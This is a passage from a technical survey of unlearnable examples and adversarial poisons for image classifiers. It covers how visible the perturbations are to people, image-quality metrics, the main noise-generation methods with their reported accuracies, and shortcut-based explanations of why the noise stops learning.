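In a stricter test, viewers try to pick out the altered image. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, and researchers often set the visibility threshold at 75% correct, as *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) does. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to identify the altered picture in 30 pairs of high-resolution face photographs at each budget. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were 60.8% correct at 8/255, which is below the threshold but better than guessing.

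Other studies found the noise easier to see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised perturbed images more than half the time from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. But participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), who sorted 25 perturbed and 25 clean images, caught only 27.4% of the perturbed ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean images at 8/255, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

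The same researchers compared four attacks, each with a budget of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images and chose the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They chose images from one attack 84% of the time, from another 54%, and from the remaining two about 30%. All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to choose half, so the percentages only measure how visible the attacks were relative to each other. Even so, they show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

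Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, state that a budget of 8/255 does not guarantee imperceptibility and use 4/255 instead. Halving the budget made their method only slightly less effective. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, networks trained on their altered images averaged 6.76% accuracy on clean test images at 4/255 and 3.77% at 8/255, compared with 72.78% for networks trained on the original images.

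Even noise with a budget of 4/255 can be too much for people who care about pictures. In *DiffUE*, Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) showed 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators 20 sets of images each, some containing their own portraits. The participants found 98.5% of the clean images acceptable, compared with 56.5% of those with error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss so that a network learns little from the picture's content. For two variants designed to be harder to defeat, they found 19.2% and 61.5% of the images acceptable. The noise had a budget of 4/255, but every set included the clean version, so participants could compare.

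### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Many papers report image-quality measures instead of asking people. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change over all the values in the image. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. The lowest possible PSNR is 36.1 under a budget of 4/255 and 30.1 under 8/255, reached when every value moves by the full budget. Wang and colleagues report 41.25, 35.54 and 30.74 on ImageNet images at 4, 8 and 16/255. These are all well above the minimum because many values move by less than the limit.

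PSNR ignores where the changes are and what pattern they form. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches instead. For an original patch x and an altered patch y, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two patches. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for values from 0 to 255, keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. Identical patches score 1. The table applies both measures to changes of exactly 8 levels in a grey patch of brightness 128 and a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50.

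| Patch and change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey, every value raised by 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Flat grey, each value moved up or down by 8 at random | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Strong texture, each value moved up or down by 8 at random | 30.1 dB | 0.99 |

The three changes have the same PSNR, but the noise on flat grey has a distinctly lower SSIM than the other two, and it is also the change a person would notice most easily. Papers usually report the average SSIM over a whole picture, which can hide a patch with a low score. If a flat sky scoring 0.48 fills a tenth of a photograph and the rest scores 0.99, the average is 0.94.

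Measures that compare pixels in matching positions also fail when a picture moves slightly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a small rotation or shift, which people hardly notice but which produces a large distance in any ℓp norm. Removing a few important edges changes what people see but produces only a small distance.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) was designed to be closer to human judgement. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, it runs both pictures through an image classifier, rescales the outputs of the internal layers, and adds up the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means more similar pictures. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity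 Metrics* (2023) starts from cases in which people and similarity measures agree on which of two images is closer to a reference, and finds that small perturbations often reverse the measures' ranking but not people's. LPIPS can therefore give a high score to a difference that nobody sees, and PGD noise is likely to cause such errors because it works by changing a network's internal outputs.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected people's ratings of adversarial images and concluded that ℓp norms do not correlate with human judgement. The other measures can also differ from viewers' ratings. In the tests by Meerza and colleagues, portraits with plain error-minimising noise had a better SSIM than portraits with a variant called stable error-minimising noise (0.70 against 0.61), but human raters saw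 weaker artefacts in the stable variant (3.31 against 3.97 on a five-point scale). The comparison is loose because the SSIM figures are for a budget of 8/255 and the ratings are for 4/255.

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports LPIPS and SSIM as measures of distortion and does not call its perturbations imperceptible at any budget. Its images have an average LPIPS of 0.09 and an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, and averages of 0.40 and 0.47 at 32/255.

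### Hard cases

Noise is easier to see on a clear sky or a white wall than on grass, because texture masks it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates the smallest change a person could see at each pixel. The map allows larger changes in busy areas and in blue, to which the eye is less sensitive than to red or green. A single ε for the whole picture is therefore too strict in some places and too loose in others. The choice of example pictures also affects how visible the noise is. Meerza and colleagues deliberately illustrated the older methods with light backgrounds, where the noise is most visible.

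Noise that varies from pixel to pixel is harder to see in a high-resolution picture than in a low-resolution one shown at the same size. Elsayed and colleagues showed their images at a width of 14.2 degrees of the viewer's field of vision. At that size, one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image covers about 27 minutes of arc and looks like a coloured square. One pixel of a photograph 1,024 pixels wide covers less than one minute of arc, about the limit of normal eyesight, so the noise blurs away. It becomes visible again when the viewer zooms in, as a photographer checking a file would. Coarser noise, with blotches many pixels wide, does not blur away.

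Wang and colleagues add the same perturbation to every image of a class, so that authorised users, who receive the patterns privately, can subtract them. A viewer might notice nothing in any single image but could see the pattern by averaging the images of a class. If a pixel's value varies by about 60 levels across the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of one class, its average varies by only 60/√5,000, or 0.85. The photographs blend into a smooth blur, and a fixed fine-grained pattern with changes of up to 4 levels stands out against it.

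**Natural-looking edits.** A change can also exceed the budget without looking like damage. Some attacks shift the hue and saturation of a whole picture, or recolour objects within a natural range. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) argues that the results look unrealistic and are easy to notice. Meerza and colleagues avoid pixel noise by altering a compact code that describes the picture's overall content. A generator then rebuilds the image from this code with slightly different tone or lighting. Participants found 98.5% of these pictures acceptable, the same share as for clean ones. The method can also add a smile or curly hair, which changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels. Somebody who knows the person would notice, but a stranger would have no reason to suspect an edit. Whether such an edit counts as imperceptible depends on whether the viewer can compare it with the original.

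### Do adversarial perturbations sway people?

People might respond to a perturbation without noticing it. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short visual processing. Participants then chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). The perturbations were computed on ten networks at once with a budget of 32/255, which is large enough to see but too small to change what an unhurried viewer would call the object. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so it had the same strength but no longer matched the image.

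People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class significantly more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. Noise that only degraded the image would not have pushed them towards a particular wrong answer.

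Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three online experiments with smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Close to 390 people took part in each. They saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. In the experiment that best rules out other explanations, one version was perturbed towards one class and the other towards a second class, neither of which was the true class. Participants' answers about the same pair changed depending on which of these two classes they were asked about, so they were not just choosing the sharper or less distorted image.

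The effect was reliable but small. Averaged over budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. At 2/255, in the experiment with two target classes, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. People made few errors when they classified single images at 16/255, so the original objects were still recognisable. The researchers found no sign that more conspicuous perturbations, as measured by a version of SSIM, had a stronger effect.

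Earlier results with more visible manipulations were mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that the agreement between people and networks was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The agreement dropped to near chance when the choice of images and answers was controlled for. That criticism applies less to the 2023 experiments, which used ordinary photographs and compared two versions of each.

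These results make "human-imperceptible" a poor name for non-robust features, which are defined by a budget and a label, not by what people can see. People do seem to respond to some of the same patterns as networks, but so weakly that they nearly always answer according to the visible object. This fits the suggestion by Springer and colleagues that many non-robust features are fragments of meaningful patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people preferred perturbations from networks built on self-attention, which compare distant parts of an image, to those from convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

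The experiments may overstate how much people respond to ordinary PGD noise. Veerabadran and colleagues computed their perturbations on several networks at once and made them survive rotation, rescaling and shifting, which favours patterns with some visible structure. Noise computed on a single ResNet-18 to spoil a training set may not have that structure. It is also hard to infer from a 52% agreement rate over many trials whether someone looking at a single protected photograph will notice anything, which is what its owner usually wants to know.

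## Two ways to make training images useless to a classifier

A perturbation that people don't notice protects an image only if it also spoils training. Researchers have two main ways to compute one. Error-minimising noise lowers the network's loss on each training image, while an adversarial poison raises it. In the papers that introduced them, error-minimising noise cut a standard network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 95% to 20%, and adversarial poisoning cut it to 6%.

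### What counts as unlearnable

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) considers an owner who has images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and releases xᵢ + δᵢ under the same labels, keeping every δᵢ within the budget ε. The released images are unlearnable if networks trained on them do badly on clean test images. The owner cannot interfere with the training or change the images after releasing them.

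Papers set different standards for how poorly the networks must perform. Huang and colleagues aim for accuracy no better than random guessing. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) requires only accuracy far below what clean images would give. The survey by Zhang and colleagues extends the term to images that spoil the fine-tuning of an image generator. Random noise meets none of these standards. When Fowl and colleagues added it to every CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the trained network still reached 90.52% accuracy.

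The word "unlearnable" is a little misleading, because networks fit these images almost perfectly and fail only on clean ones.

In mathematical terms, the owner faces a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta(\delta), x, y)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

In the right-hand part, the trainer looks for the parameters that best fit the altered images, and in the left-hand part, the owner wants those same parameters to give a high loss on clean images. Even one gradient step on the perturbations would require differentiating through the whole training run. A typical run on CIFAR-10 takes 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 39,000 parameter updates.

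Error-minimising noise and adversarial poisons both replace this problem with a simpler one that leaves out the clean test images. Neither formula guarantees that clean accuracy will fall, so the evidence that either method works comes from experiments.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues take the formula for adversarial training and replace the attacker with a helper that lowers the loss:

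$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

One way is to add noise that makes each image's loss so small that the image barely affects training. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.51, and the gradient pushes the network noticeably towards the right answer. If noise raises the probability to 0.99, the loss drops to 0.01 and the gradient on that class's output becomes forty times smaller.

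The surrogate and the noise take turns. For per-image noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Train a ResNet-18 for ten batches on the images with their current noise.
2. For every training image, run 20 steps of PGD with the sign reversed, so that the loss falls. Each step moves a pixel value by a tenth of the budget, and the noise stays within 8/255.
3. Measure the network's error on the noisy training images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to the first step.

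The training steps and the noise steps both lower the same loss, so Huang and colleagues use few training steps. A surrogate that trained for longer would learn to classify the images from their content, leaving little loss for the noise to remove. The procedure takes about 60% as long as training an ordinary network.

The noise can be per-image, with a separate pattern for each of the 50,000 training images, or per-class, with one pattern for each of the ten classes, such as frogs or trucks. The algorithm builds a class's pattern gradually by taking one PGD step on each image of that class in turn. A fifth of the training images is enough for this, which reduces the computation to about 10% of an ordinary training run.

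The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean test images. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clean → per-image noise | Clean → per-class noise |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

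The ImageNet results are less comparable than the others. Huang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255 for ImageNet, and for per-image noise they used only a fifth of the training images, which lowers the clean accuracy as well.

Noise computed on ResNet-18 also worked on other networks. On CIFAR-10, per-image noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 to 18.89% and that of DenseNet-121, a network with many more connections between its layers, to 20.25%. It was less effective on VGG-11, an older and simpler design, which reached 29.00%.

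Per-class noise is usually stronger but less impressive, because almost any pattern that identifies the class will work. Even random noise worked when every image of a class had the same pattern, although the network first learned something useful, so a trainer who stopped after about 15 passes through the data could avoid most of the damage. Error-minimising noise, by contrast, kept clean accuracy below 23% throughout training, whether it was applied per class or per image.

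*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) focuses on per-image noise, because averaging the images of a class exposes any noise pattern they share.

Per-class noise has a practical advantage because owners can prepare it before they have the images. Huang and colleagues computed per-class patterns on ImageNet and added each to the most similar CIFAR-10 class, such as the Siamese cat pattern to cats and the ox pattern to deer. Three different networks trained on the altered images classified only about 10% of clean test images correctly. The pattern can also work without covering the whole image. A randomly placed 16 × 16 patch, which covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, cut accuracy to 19.19%, but an 8 × 8 patch left it at 87.23%.

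### Adversarial poisons

Adversarial poisons come from a surrogate that has finished training, so its parameters θ* stay fixed while Fowl and colleagues look for the perturbation that raises its loss most on each image:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

They run PGD for 250 steps and keep the true label yᵢ.

Because the surrogate stays fixed, the owner can process each image separately. A company can alter photographs as users upload them, whereas the alternating procedure needs the whole dataset at once. But the owner first needs a good network trained on clean data of the same kind. Training the surrogate and making the CIFAR-10 poisons took about six hours on four GPUs. Fowl and colleagues estimate that using a ready-made surrogate and a single starting point for each perturbation would cut this time to about an eighth.

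In a second version, the class-targeted poison, every image of a class moves towards the same wrong class:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, g(y_i))$$

Here g is a fixed rule that maps each class to another class, with no two classes sharing a target. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues mapped each class to the one three places later in the class list, so cat images received frog patterns and frog images received truck patterns. The images are released with their true labels. The table gives the accuracy of a newly trained ResNet-18 on clean images.

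| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted poison, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted poison, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted poison, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted poison, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Targeting makes little difference on CIFAR-10 at the full budget, but on ImageNet the poison works only with targeting. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted PGD tends to push images into a small number of classes. They hypothesize that a pattern found on images from hundreds of classes does not help the network tell those classes apart, so the network ignores it. With targeting, each pattern goes with exactly one label.

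The poisons' effect also depends on the surrogate. A ResNet-18 trained on poisons computed on VGG-19 reached 18.53% accuracy, about three times its accuracy with poisons computed on another ResNet-18. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, the victim reached 81.79%. Ilyas and colleagues had similarly found that PGD on a robust network adds few useful patterns.

Fowl and colleagues compared their method, class-targeted poisoning, with error-minimising noise on a collection of face photographs, altering only the pictures of 50 of its 10,575 people. A recognition network trained on the collection identified those 50 people in 8% of clean photographs after class-targeted poisoning, 16% after error-minimising noise, and 86% when no pictures were altered.

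### The same images under two labels

In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, networks learned the task from perturbed images labelled with the wrong class. Adversarial poisons are similar images that keep their true labels, and training on them makes a network perform badly on the task. For example, a network trained on dog images that contain cat patterns learns to classify real cats as dogs.

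Fowl and colleagues trained on the same perturbed images with each set of labels. A ResNet-18 trained with the true labels classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, and one trained with the labels that the surrogate gave the perturbed images classified 78.98% correctly. A trainer cannot undo the poisoning by relabeling the images this way, because that requires the surrogate, and training a surrogate requires clean images.

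The poisoned networks' mistakes support this account. When the images in each class were perturbed towards one particular wrong class, the victim network confused the same pairs of classes on clean images. It correctly classified only 6.16% of the clean versions of its training images.

Two controls test whether the images really contain features of the wrong class:

- Fowl and colleagues took house-number photographs, labelled them with the surrogate's guesses about which CIFAR-10 class they showed, and trained a new network on them. It reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10. The surrogate's answers alone therefore teach a network something, but much less than the perturbed CIFAR-10 images do.
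- In the other control, they removed every cat photograph from a class-targeted set and trained on the surrogate's labels. The network could still recognise clean cats, which it had learned only from pictures of another class carrying cat patterns. It did badly on frogs, because the cats they had removed were the images that carried frog patterns.

Error-minimising noise has no such mirror image, since it pushes each picture towards its own class and leaves no wrong label to restore.

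### Why two groups disagreed about error-maximising noise

Huang and colleagues had already tested per-image error-maximising noise, which raises the loss, as a baseline for their own method, and found that it did not stop a network from learning. They reasoned that training can ignore an image with a low loss, but one with a high loss has more influence on what the network learns. Fowl and colleagues found the reverse in the same year. Their own method cut clean accuracy to 6.25%, while error-minimising noise cut it to 19.85%, close to the figure Huang and colleagues had reported.

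Neither group explains the conflict, but their settings may explain it. Huang and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD without a target class. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, the victim's accuracy was 76.35% after a single-step attack, 16.53% after 50 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250. Twenty steps is in the range where the effect is still growing quickly.

The number of steps may not explain all of it. Fowl and colleagues describe untargeted poisons as unstable, with some sets doing much less damage than others. They attribute this to the random starting point, which affects what wrong class each image ends up in. Their untargeted figures come from one of their better sets. That is a fair choice for an owner who can test several sets before releasing one, but it overstates what a single attempt would achieve. A baseline that ran few steps, had no target and made one attempt could easily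 have failed.

Differences in data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images, seem to matter little. Fowl and colleagues used augmentation when computing their perturbations, but in one comparison leaving it out raised the victim's accuracy only from 6.17% to 6.96%.

Later measurements mostly support Fowl and colleagues. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original poisons, found that networks reached 16.84% accuracy when trained on images with error-maximising noise and 26.94% with error-minimising noise. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 size to 1, a tighter limit than 8/255 on every value. Error-maximising noise can stop a network from learning when an owner computes it carefully, whatever went wrong in the 2021 baseline.

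### Noise that needs no surrogate

Both constructions train a network to perturb images. Simpler methods don't train a network, so they are fast and an owner can use them before having a dataset.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate autoregressive noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of the values before it. In a one-dimensional example, the rule for cats could be "1.5 times the last number minus half the one before". Starting from 0 and 4, it produces 6, 7 and 7.5. The rule for dogs could be "the average of the last two numbers", which produces 2, 3 and 2.5 from the same start. A detector for the cat rule subtracts each actual number from the number the rule predicts. It gives zero throughout the cat sequence, but 4, −2 and 1 on the dog sequence.

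If the cat sequence had started from other numbers, it would look different, but the detector would still give zero. Two images of a class can therefore carry different noise that follows the same rule. In the real method, the rule fills the last cell of a 3 × 3 window from the other eight, and the window slides across the picture like a convolutional network's filters. The rule has one set of weights per class and colour channel. The first rows and columns are random, and the method crops them off at the end.

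Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise were 11.75% accurate on clean images. Noise from the same ten sets of rules also reduced accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. To show how simple the patterns are, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it told the ten kinds of noise apart without error.

Sadasivan and colleagues blur the images instead of adding noise. Each class gets a secret, randomly generated 3 × 3 filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. One weight is 1 and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3, and a final rescaling keeps the pixel values in range. Processing all of CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds, compared with 0.4 hours for error-minimising noise and 0.5 hours for class-targeted poisons.

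A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images got 18.48% of clean images right. When every class received the same blur in training, accuracy was 90.47%, so the blur itself did little harm. The network trained on class-specific blurs was 99.91% accurate on test images blurred with the filter for their own class. Its accuracy dropped to 2.53% when the test images had the filter of a different class, so it had evidently learned to recognise the filters.

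Blurring is fast, but it does not keep changes within a perturbation budget ε. According to *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), the changes it makes are at least 3.8 times as large in ℓ2 norm as those of the other methods. A blurred photograph may still look natural, since cameras produce blur too, but there is no bound ε to support calling the change imperceptible.

### The methods side by side in 2026

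Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained the same networks on images from nine methods, all at a stated budget of 8/255, and compared clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. One of the nine, their own, alternates between training the surrogate and updating the noise, as Huang and colleagues do, but updates the noise with a different loss, which makes the surrogate's internal outputs similar for images of the same class and dissimilar for images of different classes.

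The table shows results for ResNet-18, ViT-B (a network built on self-attention), and a plain three-layer network without convolutions. Several of the methods are variants of error-minimising noise. The robust variant, for example, replaces the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one (*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, 2026).

| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT-B | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
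| Unaltered images | 94.45% | 90.92% | 62.12% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 27.35% | 28.54% |
| Neural tangent attack (based on a theory of very wide networks) | 23.11% | 43.55% | 44.81% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 21.67% | 48.61% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 24.16% | 62.02% |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78% | 25.52% | 54.44% |
| Game-theoretic noise (owner and trainer as opponents) | 12.04% | 17.72% | 16.97% |
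| Transferable noise (for several training methods) | 11.25% | 35.54% | 56.55% |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21% | 24.21% | 61.03% |
| Method of Zhu and colleagues | 9.95% | 15.51% | 14.16% |

On ResNet-18, the best four methods score within about two points of one another and close to the 10% expected from guessing, so their order means little. The other columns show clearer differences. Adversarial poisons and autoregressive noise sharply lower ResNet-18's accuracy but take only about a point or less off that of the three-layer network. The new method works on all three networks, and it still brought ResNet-18 down to 10.49% when Zhu and colleagues halved its budget to 4/255. They ran the comparison themselves, so an independent replication would be more useful than extra precision in these figures.

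Results for the same method vary widely between papers. Error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 scores 13.20% in the comparison by Sadasivan and colleagues, 19.93% in the original paper, 24.17% in the 2026 table and 26.94% in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. Results for adversarial poisons range from 6.25% to 22.51%. Sadasivan and colleagues rank error-minimising noise ahead of adversarial poisons, the reverse of the order in the 2026 table. The papers differ in how long they train, how they adjust the step size and how they measure the budget, so a gap of ten points between two papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

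Some of the 2026 ImageNet results were probably copied from earlier work rather than measured again. For the first 100 ImageNet classes, the results for error-minimising noise (1.26%), the neural tangent attack (8.42%) and robust error-minimising noise (13.74%) match those that Sadasivan and colleagues printed in 2023 to the second decimal. Sadasivan and colleagues had taken theirs from the paper that introduced robust error-minimising noise. The CIFAR-10 columns are therefore better evidence of how the older methods perform today.

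## Why the added noise stops learning

Error-minimising noise, adversarial poisons and autoregressive noise come from very different procedures, but a ResNet-18 trained on images altered by any of the three does badly on clean images. The noise may leave the network nothing to learn from a picture, plant a shortcut, attach genuine features to the wrong labels, or weaken the statistical link between altered and clean images. These explanations lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested several of them.

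### Planted shortcuts and reversed features

A non-robust feature predicts the label in natural images, whereas a planted shortcut predicts it only in the altered set. One can distinguish them by computing usefulness, the average of y·f(x), on clean images and again on the altered training images.

| Pattern | Usefulness on clean images | Usefulness on altered training images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust feature that the owner leaves alone | Positive | Positive |
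| Planted shortcut | About zero | Strongly positive |
| Non-robust feature that the owner reverses | Positive | Negative |

A network trained on the altered images can use only the information in the last column. Adversarial poisons belong in the third row. The false rule that cat patterns mean "dog" is also a shortcut in the broad sense, because it holds only in the training set. But cat patterns also occur in clean photographs, where the rule causes errors. A planted pattern is mostly absent from clean photographs, so a network that relies on it has little information for classifying them.

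Without the ears coordinate, the only natural signal in the simulated images with 3,072 coordinates is the sum of the faint coordinates. Divided by its standard deviation, this sum averages 2 times the label, a strength of 2, and it classifies 97.7% of images correctly.

The alternating sum, which is the sum of the odd-numbered coordinates minus the sum of the even-numbered ones, carries no class information in clean images because the faint signals cancel. If the owner adds 0.18 times the label to every odd-numbered coordinate and subtracts the same amount from every even-numbered one, the ordinary sum stays the same, but the alternating sum now has a strength of 0.18 × 55.4, or about 10.

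The best linear classifier weights each signal by its strength, so it adds 2 times the ordinary sum to 10 times the alternating sum. On altered images, the total averages 2 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 104 times the label, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake. On clean images, the alternating sum contributes only noise. The average falls to 4 times the label while the standard deviation stays at about 10.2, which reduces accuracy to 65%.

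The natural signal is still in the images, and the classifier still gives it the correct sign. But the classifier gives five times as much weight to the alternating sum, whose noise drowns out the signal. A planted strength of 20 would bring clean accuracy down to 58%, but no planted strength could bring it below 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two classes.

If the owner instead reverses the natural signal by shifting every coordinate by 0.072 against the label, the sum averages −2 times the label in the training set. The classifier then learns a negative weight and correctly classifies 97.7% of the altered images but only 2.3% of the clean ones.

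Accuracy clearly below chance is therefore a sign of reversed features. Adversarial poisons reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, error-minimising and autoregressive noise left accuracy above chance, at about 24% and 17%, as expected of planted shortcuts. Error-minimising noise pushes a frog picture towards the label "frog". If it did so with natural frog patterns, the network would learn something true about frogs and do better on clean images than it does.

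This test works only if the owner alters every class. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added artificial noise to a single CIFAR-10 class. The noise contained no natural features, but the trained network recognised only 2.7% of clean images from that class. It had presumably learned that pictures with the noise belong to the class and pictures without it do not.

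### Is there nothing left to learn?

Networks fit images with error-minimising noise almost perfectly, so they must learn something from them. Huang and colleagues intended the noise to work by shrinking each image's influence on training, but if that were its only effect, a network trained on the noisy images would hardly change.

The networks mostly learn the noise. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* tested this on four methods that give each class its own pattern or rule. Networks trained on the altered images correctly classified 86% to 100% of test images that carried the perturbation for their own class, but only 0% to 6% of those that carried the next class's. With the perturbation of a randomly chosen class, accuracy was between 10% and 15%, about what would be expected if the perturbation alone determined the prediction.

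Huang and colleagues accept this explanation for per-class noise, which they say has an explicit correlation with the label. They argue that per-image noise works differently, because every image has its own pattern and there is no such correlation. Yu and colleagues found a correlation by training a linear classifier on the noise patterns alone, giving each pattern the label of its image. The classifier labelled 100% of the per-image error-minimising patterns correctly. Although the patterns differ, those of one class have enough in common for a linear classifier to recognise them.

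### Linear separability

A linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values and chooses the class with the highest score. A dataset is linearly separable if some set of weights classifies all of it correctly. CIFAR-10 photographs are far from linearly separable. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a linear classifier correctly classified only 49.9% of the photographs it was trained on. When trained on noise patterns instead, it correctly classified 91.5% of those from untargeted adversarial poisons, and 100% of those from class-targeted poisons, error-minimising noise and two other methods.

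Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise works because it is linearly separable. A network can lower its loss quickly by learning the separable pattern, so it never comes to depend on the picture. To check that the separability did not come from the surrogate's ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear, they replaced them with smooth units. A linear classifier still fitted at least 92.7% of the patterns.

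They also tested the idea by making separable noise from random numbers, without a surrogate and without looking at the images:

1. Assign each class a random corner of a hypercube, a cube with many dimensions.
2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner. This gives the image a short list of numbers.
3. Spread each number over a block of 8 × 8 pixels.
4. Scale the result down so that the typical change is about 6/255 per value, and add it to the image.

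A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise classified 13.54% of clean images correctly. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. These results are strong evidence that a shortcut alone can stop a network from learning, because the shortcut was the only thing the experimenters changed. The noise for the ImageNet images took less than three seconds to make on one processor core, whereas error-minimising noise for the same images took more than 28,000 seconds on a graphics card.

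Linearly separable noise does not always stop learning, although Yu and colleagues call separability a sufficient condition. When they skipped the third step and gave every pixel its own value, the noise was still separable, but networks trained with the usual random crops and flips kept a high accuracy on clean images. Cropping shifts the noise, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer matches, but an 8 × 8 block mostly overlaps its old position after a shift of a few pixels. To stop learning, the noise has to predict the label after augmentation.

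Linear separability isn't necessary either. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found that a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of autoregressive noise patterns. Zhu and colleagues measured 42.09%, less than the 47.99% they got for ordinary photographs, but the noise still cut ResNet-18's test accuracy to 17.41%. This is probably because a small sliding filter can detect the autoregressive rule, while a linear classifier with one fixed weight per pixel cannot. The three-layer network that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues configured by hand had sliding filters of this kind. A network without convolutions learned from these images almost as well as from clean ones. A shortcut has to be easy for the network that trains on it, and a linear classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of what is easy for a ResNet.

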